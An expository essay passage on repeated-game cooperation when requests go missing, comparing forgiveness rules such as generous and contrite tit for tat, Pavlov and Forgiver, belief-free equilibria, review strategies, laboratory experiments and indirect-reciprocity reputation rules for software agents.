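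Klapwijk and Van Lange (2009), in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, call errors that only make things worse "negative noise", such as failing to answer an e-mail because a network broke down. Missed requests are errors of this kind, so results from models with errors in both directions are too optimistic about them, at least for strategies like tit for tat that need an accidental act of cooperation to recover.

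### How much to forgive

The usual remedy is generous tit for tat, which always returns help but also helps with probability g after a silence. An agent is now willing either because it received help, which has probability sw, or because it received none and forgave, which has probability (1 − sw)g. In the long run willingness stays constant, so

w = sw + (1 − sw)g,

which gives

w = g / [1 − s(1 − g)].

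With s = 0.9, forgiving one silence in ten raises long-run willingness from zero to 53 percent.

Too much forgiveness would make refusing profitable. Suppose B sees a request and considers refusing it, which would save c. If B helps, A will certainly be willing in the next round, and if B refuses, A will be willing only with probability g. A sees B's next request with probability s, so a refusal lowers B's chance of getting help by s(1 − g). The expected loss is δs(1 − g)b, where δ is the discount factor. Because A looks back only one round, the refusal has no other effect on what B can get later. Refusing therefore doesn't pay as long as δs(1 − g)b ≥ c, or

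g ≤ 1 − c/(δsb).

With b = 3, c = 1, s = 0.9 and δ close to 1, the limit is about 0.63, where willingness is about 94 percent. The table shows long-run averages per round for several values of g.

| Forgiveness probability g | Willingness between two agents using the rule | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to a partner that always refuses | Loss from helping that partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
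| 0.1 | 53% | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 1.46 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 1.64 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.63 | 94% | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.80 | 2.70 | 0.90 |

At the limit, a partner that always refuses earns exactly as much as one that cooperates. So does every other kind of partner, because each single act of helping or refusing is worth the same to it. Boerlijst and colleagues call strategies with this property equalizers and prove that they exist for a wide class of repeated games. Two agents that both use one are in equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing, but neither loses by changing either. (Belief-free equilibria, which cope with private monitoring, use the same kind of indifference.)

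In practice it seems wiser to keep g somewhat below the limit. Reducing it from 0.63 to 0.5 lowers the payoff of two willing agents by only 0.06 each per round, and a constant refuser then earns 0.29 less than a cooperator. But the rule is then no longer an equilibrium. A would earn more by helping even after a silence, because withholding help saves A c but loses it more than that when B retaliates. A designer who fixes the rule in an agent's code can ignore this incentive, but an agent that learns from its own payoffs may gradually come to forgive everything.

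The limit applies to every refusal separately, so it also deters an agent that refuses only 5 percent of the requests it sees. A doesn't have to detect such an agent from its record, because the agent loses more from each refusal than it gains.

### More missed requests leave less room to forgive

In the helping game, the classic limit on how often generous tit for tat can forgive is 1 − c/b, which is 0.67 here. This assumes that every request gets through and that the future counts as much as the present. Missed requests lower the limit because they weaken the threat of withholding help. If A might have missed B's request anyway, B loses less when A is no longer willing to help. But more missed requests also mean that willing agents fail to answer each other more often, so they need to forgive more.

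The next table compares the forgiveness needed to keep willingness at 90 percent with the most forgiveness that still deters refusal. It assumes δ is close to 1.

| Seeing probability s | Forgiveness needed for 90% willingness | Most forgiveness that deters refusal | Willingness at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8% | 66% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 63% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 58% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 52% | 79% |
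| 0.5 | 82% | 33% | 50% |

The two requirements cannot both be met when s is below about 0.83. When s is below one third, even strict tit for tat fails to deter refusal, because an agent that refuses has too little help to lose. A better channel therefore reduces the number of silences and lets the agents forgive a larger share of those that remain.

Delay has a similar effect to a poor channel. Suppose δ is 0.99 per round, but both agents need help only once every ten rounds. B then faces the consequences of a refusal ten rounds later. This delay reduces the effective discount factor to about 0.90 and the limit from 63 to 59 percent.

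### Contrition only works for agents that know they failed

Under generous tit for tat, A forgives silences at random because it doesn't know which were innocent. Contrite tit for tat is meant to forgive only the silences that deserve it. Each agent is in good or bad standing, and an agent is provoked when it is in good standing and its partner is not. An agent that refuses to help without being provoked loses its good standing, and helping restores it. A contrite agent helps unless provoked.

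Suppose B means to help in round 2 but runs out of computing budget. B is now in bad standing and knows it. In round 3, A withholds help, but B accepts this and helps A anyway. A's refusal is justified, so A keeps its good standing, and B's help restores its own. In round 4 both help again, so B misses one round of help in total.

Contrition can't end a quarrel in which neither agent thinks it is at fault. Boerlijst and colleagues show that after one contrite player misreads the other's move, the two take turns retaliating, as in ordinary tit for tat.

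A missed request has the same effect, because B doesn't know that it has lost its good standing. If A later misses a request too, both agents refuse permanently, and each blames the other. Contrition gives willing agents no more protection against missed requests than tit for tat does. It could work only if B learned which request it had missed, since both agents would then agree about B's standing.

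The failure is easy to overlook because contrite tit for tat handles other errors so well. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) studied random mistakes in carrying out a choice. They found that generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit for tat was even better because it restored cooperation quickly without risking exploitation.

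Boerlijst and colleagues reached a similar result by simulating evolution. They started with populations that always defected, let new strategies appear at random, and made moves go wrong one time in a thousand. When the temptation to defect was high, 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit for tat or close variants of it, and 71 did when it was low. But the players always saw each other's moves correctly and knew their own, so the results don't carry over to agents that miss requests.

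### Win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver

Another well-known strategy, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move if that went well and changes it otherwise. In the helping game, this means helping if both agents did the same thing in the last round and refusing if they did different things. (Many papers call it Pavlov.)

It can recover from a missed request without knowing about it. Suppose B misses A's request in round 2 and considers itself to have been willing to help in that round.

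| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Helps | Silent, but believes all is well |
| 3 | Refuses, because its help brought nothing | Helps |
| 4 | Refuses, because refusing paid off | Refuses, because its help brought nothing |
| 5 | Helps, because refusing brought nothing | Helps, for the same reason |

Under win-stay lose-shift, both agents treat mutual refusal as a signal to start helping again, and they receive it at the same time. But an agent that always refuses triggers this signal every second round, so win-stay lose-shift helps it half the time. Wu and Axelrod found that the strategy was not robust, and Boerlijst and colleagues note that it does very poorly in a population of defectors.

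Boerlijst and colleagues also propose a more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, which waits for two rounds of mutual refusal before it helps again. It corrects both execution and perception errors, and a constant refuser can exploit it only in every third round. However, each accident interrupts cooperation for longer.

Win-stay lose-shift depends on both agents moving at once. When they take turns, a missed request leads to a cycle in which each agent helps only one time in three. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues studied this turn-taking version of the game in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). Their model is unusually close to missed requests because its players don't notice their own mistakes. However, a mistake in the model can also turn an intended refusal into help.

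"Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma" compared all 26 strategies that need at most two internal states. The most successful, Forgiver, refuses once after a refusal and then helps again, whatever the other player did in the meantime. Each act of help gave the recipient 3 points and took 1 from the helper, and the error rate was 5 percent. Populations evolved from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies, and 77 percent of them settled on a cooperative mixture that was about 83 percent Forgiver. The rest ended with strategies that always refuse or that stop helping for good after one refusal. In games of 100 rounds, two Forgivers playing each other earned about 175 points each, while two tit-for-tat players earned about 105 each.

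Forgiver recovers from a single refusal only if the agents take turns, the opposite of win-stay lose-shift. If both act at once, B responds to A's refusal in round 3 by refusing in round 4, just as A starts helping again. A sees this as a new offence and refuses in round 5, and the two alternate refusals permanently. When they take turns, B's retaliation arrives while A is due to forgive anyway, so A ignores it and the quarrel ends.

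The next table compares the rules for s = 0.9. It gives each agent's long-run willingness toward a partner using the same rule and toward one that always refuses. An agent that misses a request does not count the miss as a refusal.

| Rule | Same rule, both ask at once | Same rule, taking turns | Partner always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Contrite tit for tat | 0% | 0% | 0% |
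| Win-stay lose-shift | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Forgiver | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Generous tit for tat, g = 0.5 | 91% | 91% | 50% |

The last three rules are equally generous to a constant refuser, but generous tit for tat gets much more cooperation in return. Its forgiveness is random, so two agents can't get stuck in a fixed pattern of punishing each other. It also works the same way whether or not the agents act simultaneously, which matters for software agents that send requests whenever they need something.

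### How people play when mistakes happen

People seem to arrive at forgiveness without these calculations. In Klapwijk and Van Lange's first experiment, 204 participants delivered parcels through a virtual city for a partner who also delivered parcels for them. The slower the delivery, the more the deliverer earned and the more the other person lost. The partner was really a computer that always delivered quickly, always delivered slowly, or copied the participant's last delivery time. In some conditions, hidden roadblocks delayed its deliveries by seven seconds in two or four of the eight rounds. Participants knew that roadblocks could occur, but while they waited for a parcel they saw only how long it was taking.

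The delays did not significantly reduce cooperation on average across the three kinds of partner. But participants trusted the partner less, considered it less moral and felt worse about its behaviour, so mistakes can damage a relationship before they affect how anyone acts. A second study compared strict tit for tat with a partner that gave slightly more than it received and one that gave slightly less. From both studies, Klapwijk and Van Lange conclude that generous partners limit the damage from noise better than tit for tat does.

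Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, looked more closely at the strategies people use. At Harvard, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing, and in the main conditions each move had a 1 in 8 chance of being switched to its opposite. Players learned when their own move had been switched, but not when their partner's had. These were execution errors, so contrition was possible.

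The researchers measured leniency and forgiveness. A player is lenient if it keeps cooperating after its partner's first defection, and forgiving if it retaliates but later goes back to cooperating. The table gives the results for each player's last four games.

| Benefit divided by cost | Cooperation overall | Lenient choices | Forgiving choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
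| 2.5 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

When the benefit of cooperating was four times the cost and no moves went wrong, players were lenient only 42 percent of the time and forgiving 19 percent. Many said afterwards that they had excused their partner's first defection because they thought it was probably an error. Noise therefore made people more patient, but not in proportion to its amount. Players were somewhat more lenient with an error rate of 1 in 16 than with 1 in 8, which the researchers could not explain.

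Few players used tit for tat when cooperation was worthwhile, and the analysis found no sign of win-stay lose-shift. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before retaliating. When the benefit of cooperating was four times the cost, the best strategy that people used was tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Given how the others played, it earned an expected 29.7 points per game, compared with 29.0 for tit for tat and 21.0 for always defecting.

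A player can exploit tit for two tats, though, by defecting every second round, which never triggers retaliation. Nobody in the experiment seemed to do this much, and other ways of exploiting lenient players would have gained very little. Software agents that can search through many strategies may be quicker to find such weaknesses, which is another reason to forgive at random instead of on a fixed schedule.

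### When the other side's intention is visible

In *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), the same three researchers let players see both what their partner had meant to do and what had happened. The error rate was again 1 in 8. The comparison groups included the earlier experiment's players, who saw only outcomes, and others whose moves never went wrong.

| Benefit divided by cost | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
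|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

The figures show how often players cooperated in their last four games. When players could see their partner's intentions, cooperation returned to roughly the level reached without errors. When a partner's intention differed from the outcome, players' next moves matched the intention 82 percent of the time.

Players also used simpler strategies when they could see their partner's intentions. About three quarters or more of the cooperative strategies then depended on at most one previous round, compared with 43 percent when intentions were hidden. When the benefit was four times the cost, leniency fell from 66 to 55 percent once intentions were visible. Much of the patience in the first experiment may therefore have been a way of finding out what the partner meant.

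A small group of players still cared about outcomes. With the lower benefit, about 15 percent used a strategy that treated accidental defections like deliberate ones. With the higher benefit, about 19 percent used one that excused a partner who had meant to defect but cooperated by accident.

For software agents, the closest equivalent to a visible intention is a record of whether B saw the request and what it decided. The match isn't exact, because an agent that missed a request had no intention about it. But the experiment suggests that such a record could improve cooperation more than a more sophisticated forgiveness rule would. With it, A could forgive every missed request and punish every refusal, so forgiveness would no longer weaken deterrence.

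### When exploiters are common

All the arguments for forgiveness assume that A meets enough partners willing to return it. Fudenberg and colleagues found that more forgiving strategies earned less when cooperating gave the partner only 1.5 times what the cooperator gave up. Always defecting earned 3.7 points per game, and never cooperating again after one defection earned 3.0. Tit for tat earned 2.4, tit for two tats earned 1.5, and always cooperating lost 1.3.

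The deterrence calculation helps explain this. Errors could go in either direction, so a defection didn't always register and retaliation didn't always happen. A player who defected against tit-for-tat lost only about 0.98 points in the next round for each point saved. Even without forgiveness, retaliation was slightly too weak to make cooperation worthwhile.

Zagorsky and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they reduced the benefit from three to two times the cost, the share of populations that settled on Forgiver's alliance fell from 77 to 33 percent, and more than half settled on the unforgiving strategy instead. With an error rate of 5 percent, the benefit must exceed about 2.3 times the cost for Forgiver to keep out agents that always refuse. Zagorsky and colleagues add that forgiveness also fails when cooperation is valuable but exploiters dominate the population.

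The starting population matters for the same reason. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that strict and contrite tit for tat can both establish themselves among defectors because they lose very little to a partner that never cooperates. Generous tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift keep losing to defectors because of their generosity, and need some other strategy to make the population more cooperative first.

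How harsh should A be, then? Suppose a share x of its partners always refuse, and the rest use the same generous tit-for-tat rule as A. In long relationships with s = 0.9, A's average payoff per round is

1.8(1 − x)w − 0.9xg,

where w is the willingness between two generous agents. The first term is what A gains from willing partners, and the second is what it wastes on refusers. The best value of g depends on how common refusers are:

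| Share of partners that always refuse | Best forgiveness probability |
|---|---|
| Up to about 30% | 63%, the most that deters refusal |
| 50% | 39% |
| 80% | 14% |
| More than 95% | 0% |

Forgiveness is worthwhile even when most partners are exploiters, because forgiving a few percent of refusals keeps cooperation with the other partners from collapsing completely. If 10 percent of agents always refuse, as in the earlier examples, the need to deter refusal limits A's forgiveness to a much lower rate than the losses from helping those agents would.

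These figures apply when A treats every partner alike, but it doesn't have to. A can start with the forgiveness probability that suits the whole population and lower it for a partner that stays silent when contacted through several independent channels. A then loses little to a partner that always refuses, while a partner with a broken inbox can still resume cooperating when its messages start arriving again.

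## Punishing when neither side knows what the other saw

The forgiveness rules in the last section work if a designer hard-codes them into an agent. An agent that chooses each move for itself will punish a silence only if it expects to gain from doing so, which depends on what it thinks the other agent saw and expects. The easiest case is public monitoring, where both agents see the same evidence, even if that evidence is unreliable.

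### Punishing agents that nobody suspects

Economists first worked this out for cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls if a firm cheats by producing more, but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

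In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand, and every firm knows this. They fight the price war anyway, because if they called it off on the grounds that nobody had cheated, a firm could gain by cheating and blaming weak demand.

The helping game works the same way if a shared log shows both agents which requests went unanswered, but not why. With b = 3, c = 1 and s = 0.9 as before, and a discount factor close to 1, A and B could agree to stop helping for one round after any unanswered request. This deters refusals, but 19 percent of cooperative rounds contain at least one missed request, so the agents average only 1.51 per round. They do better if they stop for six rounds, but only after both requests go unanswered in the same round. (Five rounds would be too few to deter a refusal.) Both requests are missed by accident in only one cooperative round in a hundred,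 so the average rises to 1.70.

Without any punishment, two willing agents would get 1.80. Punishment lowers this by 0.10, which equals (1 − s)c, and making the agents more patient does not reduce the loss. The punishment happens even though neither agent blames the other, since each is certain that the other missed the request.

A badly chosen punishment can do more harm than good. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly contributed to a common fund and could pay to punish one another. Harsher punishments raised net payoffs when everyone's contributions were visible. When the information was noisy, a standard punishment left people significantly worse off than no punishment, even in the long run. A severe punishment increased cooperation enough to bring them back to roughly where they would have been without punishment.

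### When the evidence shows who was silent

Stopping all help is wasteful because it hurts both agents. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) identified conditions under which patient players can avoid nearly all of this waste. A folk theorem is a proof that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least what it could secure alone. Their theorem requires that, for some choice of actions, one player's deviation never produces the same pattern of public evidence as another's.

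A log that identifies the unanswered request meets this condition. Suppose each agent gets an occasional day off, on which it may refuse to help. If the log shows that B was silent, B gives its next day off to A. B then has to help on a day when it would have refused, and A may refuse on an extra day. On average, this moves 3.6 from B to A without changing the total, and B loses more than the 1 it could gain by refusing. Patient agents can make days off so rare that they lose almost nothing by allowing them.

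If the log recorded only whether any request had gone unanswered, a refusal by A would look the same as a refusal by B. The agents could not tell which of them owed the other, so they could only punish both. A market price has the same weakness when similar firms produce similar amounts.

### Why private punishment unravels

Without the log, A knows whether it gave help and whether it received any, but it can't see B's records. This is called private monitoring, and it is the usual situation after a missed request.

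Suppose both agents plan to help until one of their own requests is met with silence, and then stop for good. In the first round A helps B but gets no help itself. B's plan was to help, so A concludes that B must have missed the request. A also knows that B received help and so will carry on helping. If A stops now, it can expect one more round of help, worth 2.7, and nothing afterwards. If it ignores the silence, the two agents effectively start again, which is worth about 10.3 to A. So A ignores it. B can work this out too, so it knows it could have refused the first request without being punished.

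Under public monitoring, A would have no such choice, because B would have seen the same log entry and stopped helping regardless of what A did.

The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, explain that private monitoring rules out any equilibrium in which agents are certain to cooperate and also punish a single bad signal. The more A trusts B, the less reason A has to punish, and the threat of punishment that kept B cooperating disappears. Any cooperative equilibrium therefore has to involve some randomness. In the packet-forwarding method described earlier, nodes randomise at the start, so a bad signal gives each node a reason to doubt its partner.

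Another solution is to make private evidence almost public. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) reviews results showing that equilibria of the public game remain equilibria if the two players' signals nearly always agree and the strategies rely on a limited stretch of history. Two agents whose logs come from the same server might agree often enough. This condition is furthest from being met when only the sender knows about a request.

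### Making beliefs irrelevant

Michele Piccione, and later Ely and Välimäki in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999), found a way for agents to punish without guessing what anyone saw. In the helping game, their method amounts to generous tit for tat with forgiveness set exactly at the limit derived in the last section, about 63 percent.

At the limit, B loses exactly as much by refusing as it saves, so it is indifferent between helping and refusing. This is true whether A has just received help or has been met with silence five times in a row, because B can no longer affect A's current move, and A's next move depends only on what B does now. B therefore doesn't need to guess what A has seen.

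A is in the same position when B is silent. Under the plan to stop helping for good, A preferred not to punish the silence. Here, helping lowers A's payoff by 1 and increases the help it can expect from B by exactly 1. A therefore loses nothing by withholding help 37 percent of the time, so the threat is credible even if A is sure that B is innocent.

*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) gives the general definition. A pair of strategies is a belief-free equilibrium if, after every possible history, each player's strategy is still a best response whatever the other player has privately seen and done. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) uses such equilibria because with them players never have to calculate a belief.

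The method needs a reasonably reliable channel and some patience, and more of both if errors can also make a refusal look like help. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) calculates when, with such errors, one player can fix the other's payoff whatever the other does. If the benefit is three times the cost and the error rate is 10 percent, the discount factor must be at least 0.42. The player can then fix the other's payoff anywhere between about 6 and 94 percent of the payoff from full cooperation. At an error rate of one third, no such strategy exists, however patient the players are.

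*Belief-free Equilibrium of Packet Forwarding Game in Ad Hoc Networks* (Kamhoua, Pissinou and colleagues, 2010) applies the idea to network relays that can't observe each other perfectly. *Cooperation In Ad Hoc Networks With Noisy Channels* (Wang, Chatterjee and Kwiat, 2009) also treats forwarding as a game with private monitoring and gives each node a small state machine to follow. In the paper's simulations, the network performed nearly as well as one whose nodes always cooperated.

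### Is indifference enough?

An indifferent agent has no more reason to help than to refuse. Heller shows that this indifference can make helping unstable. Suppose that everyone uses the 63 percent rule and a few agents that always refuse join the population. The newcomers earn 1.70 against the rule's users, exactly what the users earn against each other. When two newcomers meet, each gets 0, whereas a user that meets a newcomer loses 0.57. The newcomers never do worse than the users and sometimes do better, so they spread until hardly anyone helps. Heller proves that permanent mutual refusal is the only belief-free equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that passes even a mild test of stability.

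A designer can answer this by keeping forgiveness somewhat below the limit, as the last section recommended. Refusers then earn less than the rule's users and stop spreading, but the rule is no longer an equilibrium. Heller's objection is therefore serious for agents that adapt or copy whatever earns most, and much less serious for agents whose rule one designer controls. In favour of belief-free equilibria, Heller also cites work by Sugaya and Takahashi showing that, in general, they are the only equilibria that survive small changes in how players monitor each other.

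Another objection is the lost efficiency. As with the shared log, two agents at the limit earn 1.70, and the loss of (1 − s)c remains however patient they are. Ely and Välimäki's folk theorem removes this loss only by assuming nearly perfect monitoring. Ely and colleagues found that in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free equilibria do not yield a folk theorem even with nearly perfect monitoring.

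The rule may also be hard to learn. At exactly the right forgiveness probability, every move earns the same payoff, so an agent that learns from its payoffs has no reason to move towards that probability. The right value also depends on s and δ. If A sets forgiveness at 63 percent for a channel with s = 0.9, but s is really 0.8, the true limit is 58 percent and B gains by refusing everything. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that stay optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor, and this rule would not qualify. But a designer can calculate the rule in one line, and an agent using it needs to remember only whether its last request brought help. Setting forgiveness somewhat below the limit allows for moderate errors in s.

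### Judging many rounds together

Players who use review strategies collect evidence before punishing, which reduces the efficiency loss. The economist Roy Radner introduced the idea in the 1980s, and Hitoshi Matsushima combined it with the belief-free approach. According to Ely and colleagues, Matsushima proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma that holds even when each signal is almost uninformative, as long as the players' signals are independent given their actions.

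Suppose A reviews B after every 100 requests and punishes B only if it was silent after at least 20 of them. A willing agent is silent about 10 times and fails the review about once in 500. To deter even one refusal, the punishment must take about 427 points from B, the value of roughly 158 rounds of help. This is harsh, but a willing agent fails so rarely that its average loss is below 0.01 per round, compared with 0.10 when A judges each silence separately.

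A review also deters an agent that refuses only 5 percent of the requests it sees. A can't reliably identify such an agent from 100 requests, but the refusals raise the agent's chance of failing the review to about 8 percent. The agent therefore loses around 35 points in expectation, while its refusals save it only 4.5.

Private monitoring makes it hard for B to wait until it is safely below the threshold and then start refusing requests. B doesn't know how many requests it missed, so it can't tell how many it could still refuse without being punished. If A published a running total, B could time its refusals.

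Reviews have weaknesses, though. A partner that always refuses receives help for 100 rounds before A reacts. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, so an outage that blocks 20 requests would lead A to punish a willing partner for a very long time. A must also be willing to carry out the punishment, which is why Matsushima needed the underlying belief-free construction. Heller argues that equilibria of this kind are unstable for the same reason as simpler ones.

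### Reporting what each agent saw

Agents can also try to make private evidence public by talking. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima proved folk theorems for players who publicly report their private signals, sometimes after a delay.

A might falsely report that B was silent if A could gain by it. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) explains that Kandori and Matsushima solve this problem by making each player's future payoff independent of its own report. A's report can influence how C treats B but must not change the payoff A can expect, so A has nothing to gain by lying. Kandori and Matsushima's conditions also require the other players' signals to reveal which of any two players deviated, so two agents on their own can't use this arrangement.

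Here too the players are indifferent about something, in this case whether to tell the truth, but they strictly prefer to cooperate. Heller argues that this makes the equilibria more stable than belief-free ones. McLean and colleagues go further and require every deviation that affects play, including a false report, to lower the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. They prove a folk theorem under this requirement, using conditions on how all the players' messages relate to one another.

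*Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) found that people who talked before a repeated game cooperated at very high rates at the start, and that with perfect monitoring this talk was enough to keep cooperation high. An earlier version of the study reports that communication improved efficiency under perfect, public and private monitoring.

### What patient agents can achieve in principle

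Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games with private monitoring if each player can receive enough different signals. The players do not need messages or shared random numbers. So private monitoring alone does not prevent two patient agents from cooperating almost fully.

The folk theorem is of limited use to A. An agent that observes only help or silence has two possible signals, which may be too few for the theorem to apply. Timeouts, error codes and partial results would give it more. The theorem also shows only that suitable strategies exist. Permanent mutual refusal is an equilibrium too, and the theorem gives two agents no way to settle on the better one.

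Real agents also have limited patience. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on how strong players' incentives can be, based on their discount factor, the precision of monitoring and how much their payoffs vary in equilibrium. The limit applies to both public and private monitoring. An agent can't assume that a long relationship will make up for a channel that reveals almost nothing.

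### What people do in the laboratory

If private monitoring requires such delicate strategies, it should make cooperation much harder for people. Aoyagi and colleagues tested this with 206 participants at New York University, who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. Under perfect monitoring, players saw their partner's move. Under public and private monitoring, they instead saw a signal of the move that was wrong 10 percent of the time. Only players under public monitoring could also see the signal their partner received. Expected payoffs were identical in all three conditions, and the benefit of cooperation was 3.8 times its cost.

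| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round, last four games | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds, last four games | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and getting a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperation after defecting and getting a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Estimated share of forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

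People cooperated as much under private monitoring as when they saw every move. The 12-point gap in cooperation between public and private monitoring over all rounds was not statistically significant. Partners chose the same action in 66 percent of rounds under private monitoring, well above what independent choices would have produced, and in 71 percent under public monitoring.

They did not manage this by playing the belief-free equilibrium, at least not in its simplest form. In that equilibrium, a good signal should raise a player's chance of cooperating by 29 percentage points under perfect monitoring and 37 in the noisy conditions, because a less reliable signal needs a stronger response. The actual increases were 35 points under perfect monitoring, 25 under public monitoring and 30 under private monitoring. People responded most strongly when the signal was most reliable, the opposite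 of the prediction. Matsushima and Toyama had found the same pattern when they varied the amount of noise.

Under private monitoring, the most common cooperative strategy, used by an estimated 20 percent of players, resembles a crude review of the partner's record. The player keeps a score that starts at zero, adds one for each good signal and subtracts one for each bad signal, and keeps the score between −2 and 2. The player cooperates as long as the score is not negative, so a partner with a good recent record can have two bad signals in a row without being punished. About 27 percent of players always defected.

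These results are encouraging but not conclusive for agents that miss requests. Errors in the experiment went in both directions, and players always knew they had a decision to make. After each game they also saw everything both sides had done and observed, so they could learn how often a bad signal had been a mistake. An agent that never finds out which requests it missed cannot learn this.

The participants also kept the same partner throughout each game. Aoyagi and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Duffy and Ochs, in which people changed partners every round and saw only their own interactions. In theory, patient players can cooperate even then if anyone who meets a defector refuses to cooperate with everyone afterward, because the refusals spread through the group and eventually hurt the first defector. In the experiment, however, cooperation broke down. If agents that sometimes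 miss requests followed the same rule, one lost message would lead an agent to stop helping anyone.

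## Reputation when observers miss part of what happened

In a large group, A may never need B's help again, so B loses little if only A refuses B's next request. B has more to lose if other agents learn how it behaves. Indirect reciprocity is cooperation sustained by this larger potential loss. Agents help those with good reputations, and onlookers update an agent's reputation based on what they see it do. But an onlooker who sees only part of a quarrel may think badly of an agent that did nothing wrong.

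The standard models pick two agents at random for each round of the helping game, and only one of them needs help. Onlookers then label the potential helper good or bad, and agents help those they consider good. When an agent misses a request, onlookers see silence and treat it as a refusal. Missed requests fit these models better than they fit the two-agent models, where contrition failed because it relied on an agent knowing that it had failed its partner. In the standard models, an agent acts only on its opinion of the asker, not on its opinion of itself, so it doesn't matter whether it knows that it failed to help.

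### Four ways to judge a refusal

*Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) compares four rules for assigning labels. Under all four, helping a good agent earns a good label and refusing to help one earns a bad label. The rules differ in how onlookers judge behaviour towards an agent they consider bad. Refusing to help such an agent is a justified refusal.

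| Rule | Helping a bad agent | Refusing a bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Suppose everyone starts with a good reputation. A ignores a request from B, and B later withholds help from A. Agent D sees both events, but agent C sees only B's refusal. D now considers A bad, while C still considers A good.

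| Rule | D's opinion of B | C's opinion of B |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring and shunning avoid a split only by giving B a bad label for a justified refusal. Under image scoring, any agent that then refuses B also gets a bad label, as does any agent that refuses that second agent. If one request in ten goes missing, the share of good labels shrinks by a tenth each round, the same decay as between two tit-for-tat players.

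Suppose C considers B bad and D considers B good. Under both simple standing and stern judging, this disagreement can lead to disagreements about other agents. If C refuses to help B, D sees C refuse a good agent and lowers its opinion of C. The rules differ when another agent helps B. Under simple standing, C and D both approve of the helper, because helping is good whatever B's reputation. Under stern judging, D approves but C condemns the helper for supporting a bad agent, so they now disagree about the helper as well.

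All of this may have started with a lost message, since A may never have seen B's request.

### When each onlooker forms its own opinion

Stern judging works well despite missed requests as long as everyone sees every event and judges it correctly. In *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013), the share of agents with a good reputation is then 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the chance that intended help fails. If agents miss one request in ten, 91 percent of them have a good reputation. For b = 3 and c = 1, agents average a payoff of 1.64 per round, compared with 1.80 if everyone helped whenever they saw a request.

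Uchida and Sasaki then let some onlookers miss each event, or occasionally assign the wrong label. Either change lowers the share of good opinions to exactly one half, however rare the missed events or wrong labels are, and lowers the average payoff in the example to 0.90. They also simulated 100 agents that all began with good reputations. In this simulation, 99 percent of the population saw each event, and onlookers misjudged 1 percent of what they saw. After 5,000 interactions, or about 50 decisions per agent, the good and bad labels looked random.

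A short calculation shows why such small errors do so much damage. Suppose everyone sees every event, and let x be the chance that two onlookers disagree about an agent. Under stern judging, if they disagree about the asker, they will also disagree about the potential helper, whatever it does, unless exactly one of them makes an error. If p is the chance that exactly one does, then in the long run

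x = x(1 − p) + (1 − x)p,

which gives x = 1/2 for any p above zero. Two onlookers then agree no more often than two coin tosses would. Uchida and Sasaki point out that stern judging has no mechanism for repairing disagreements.

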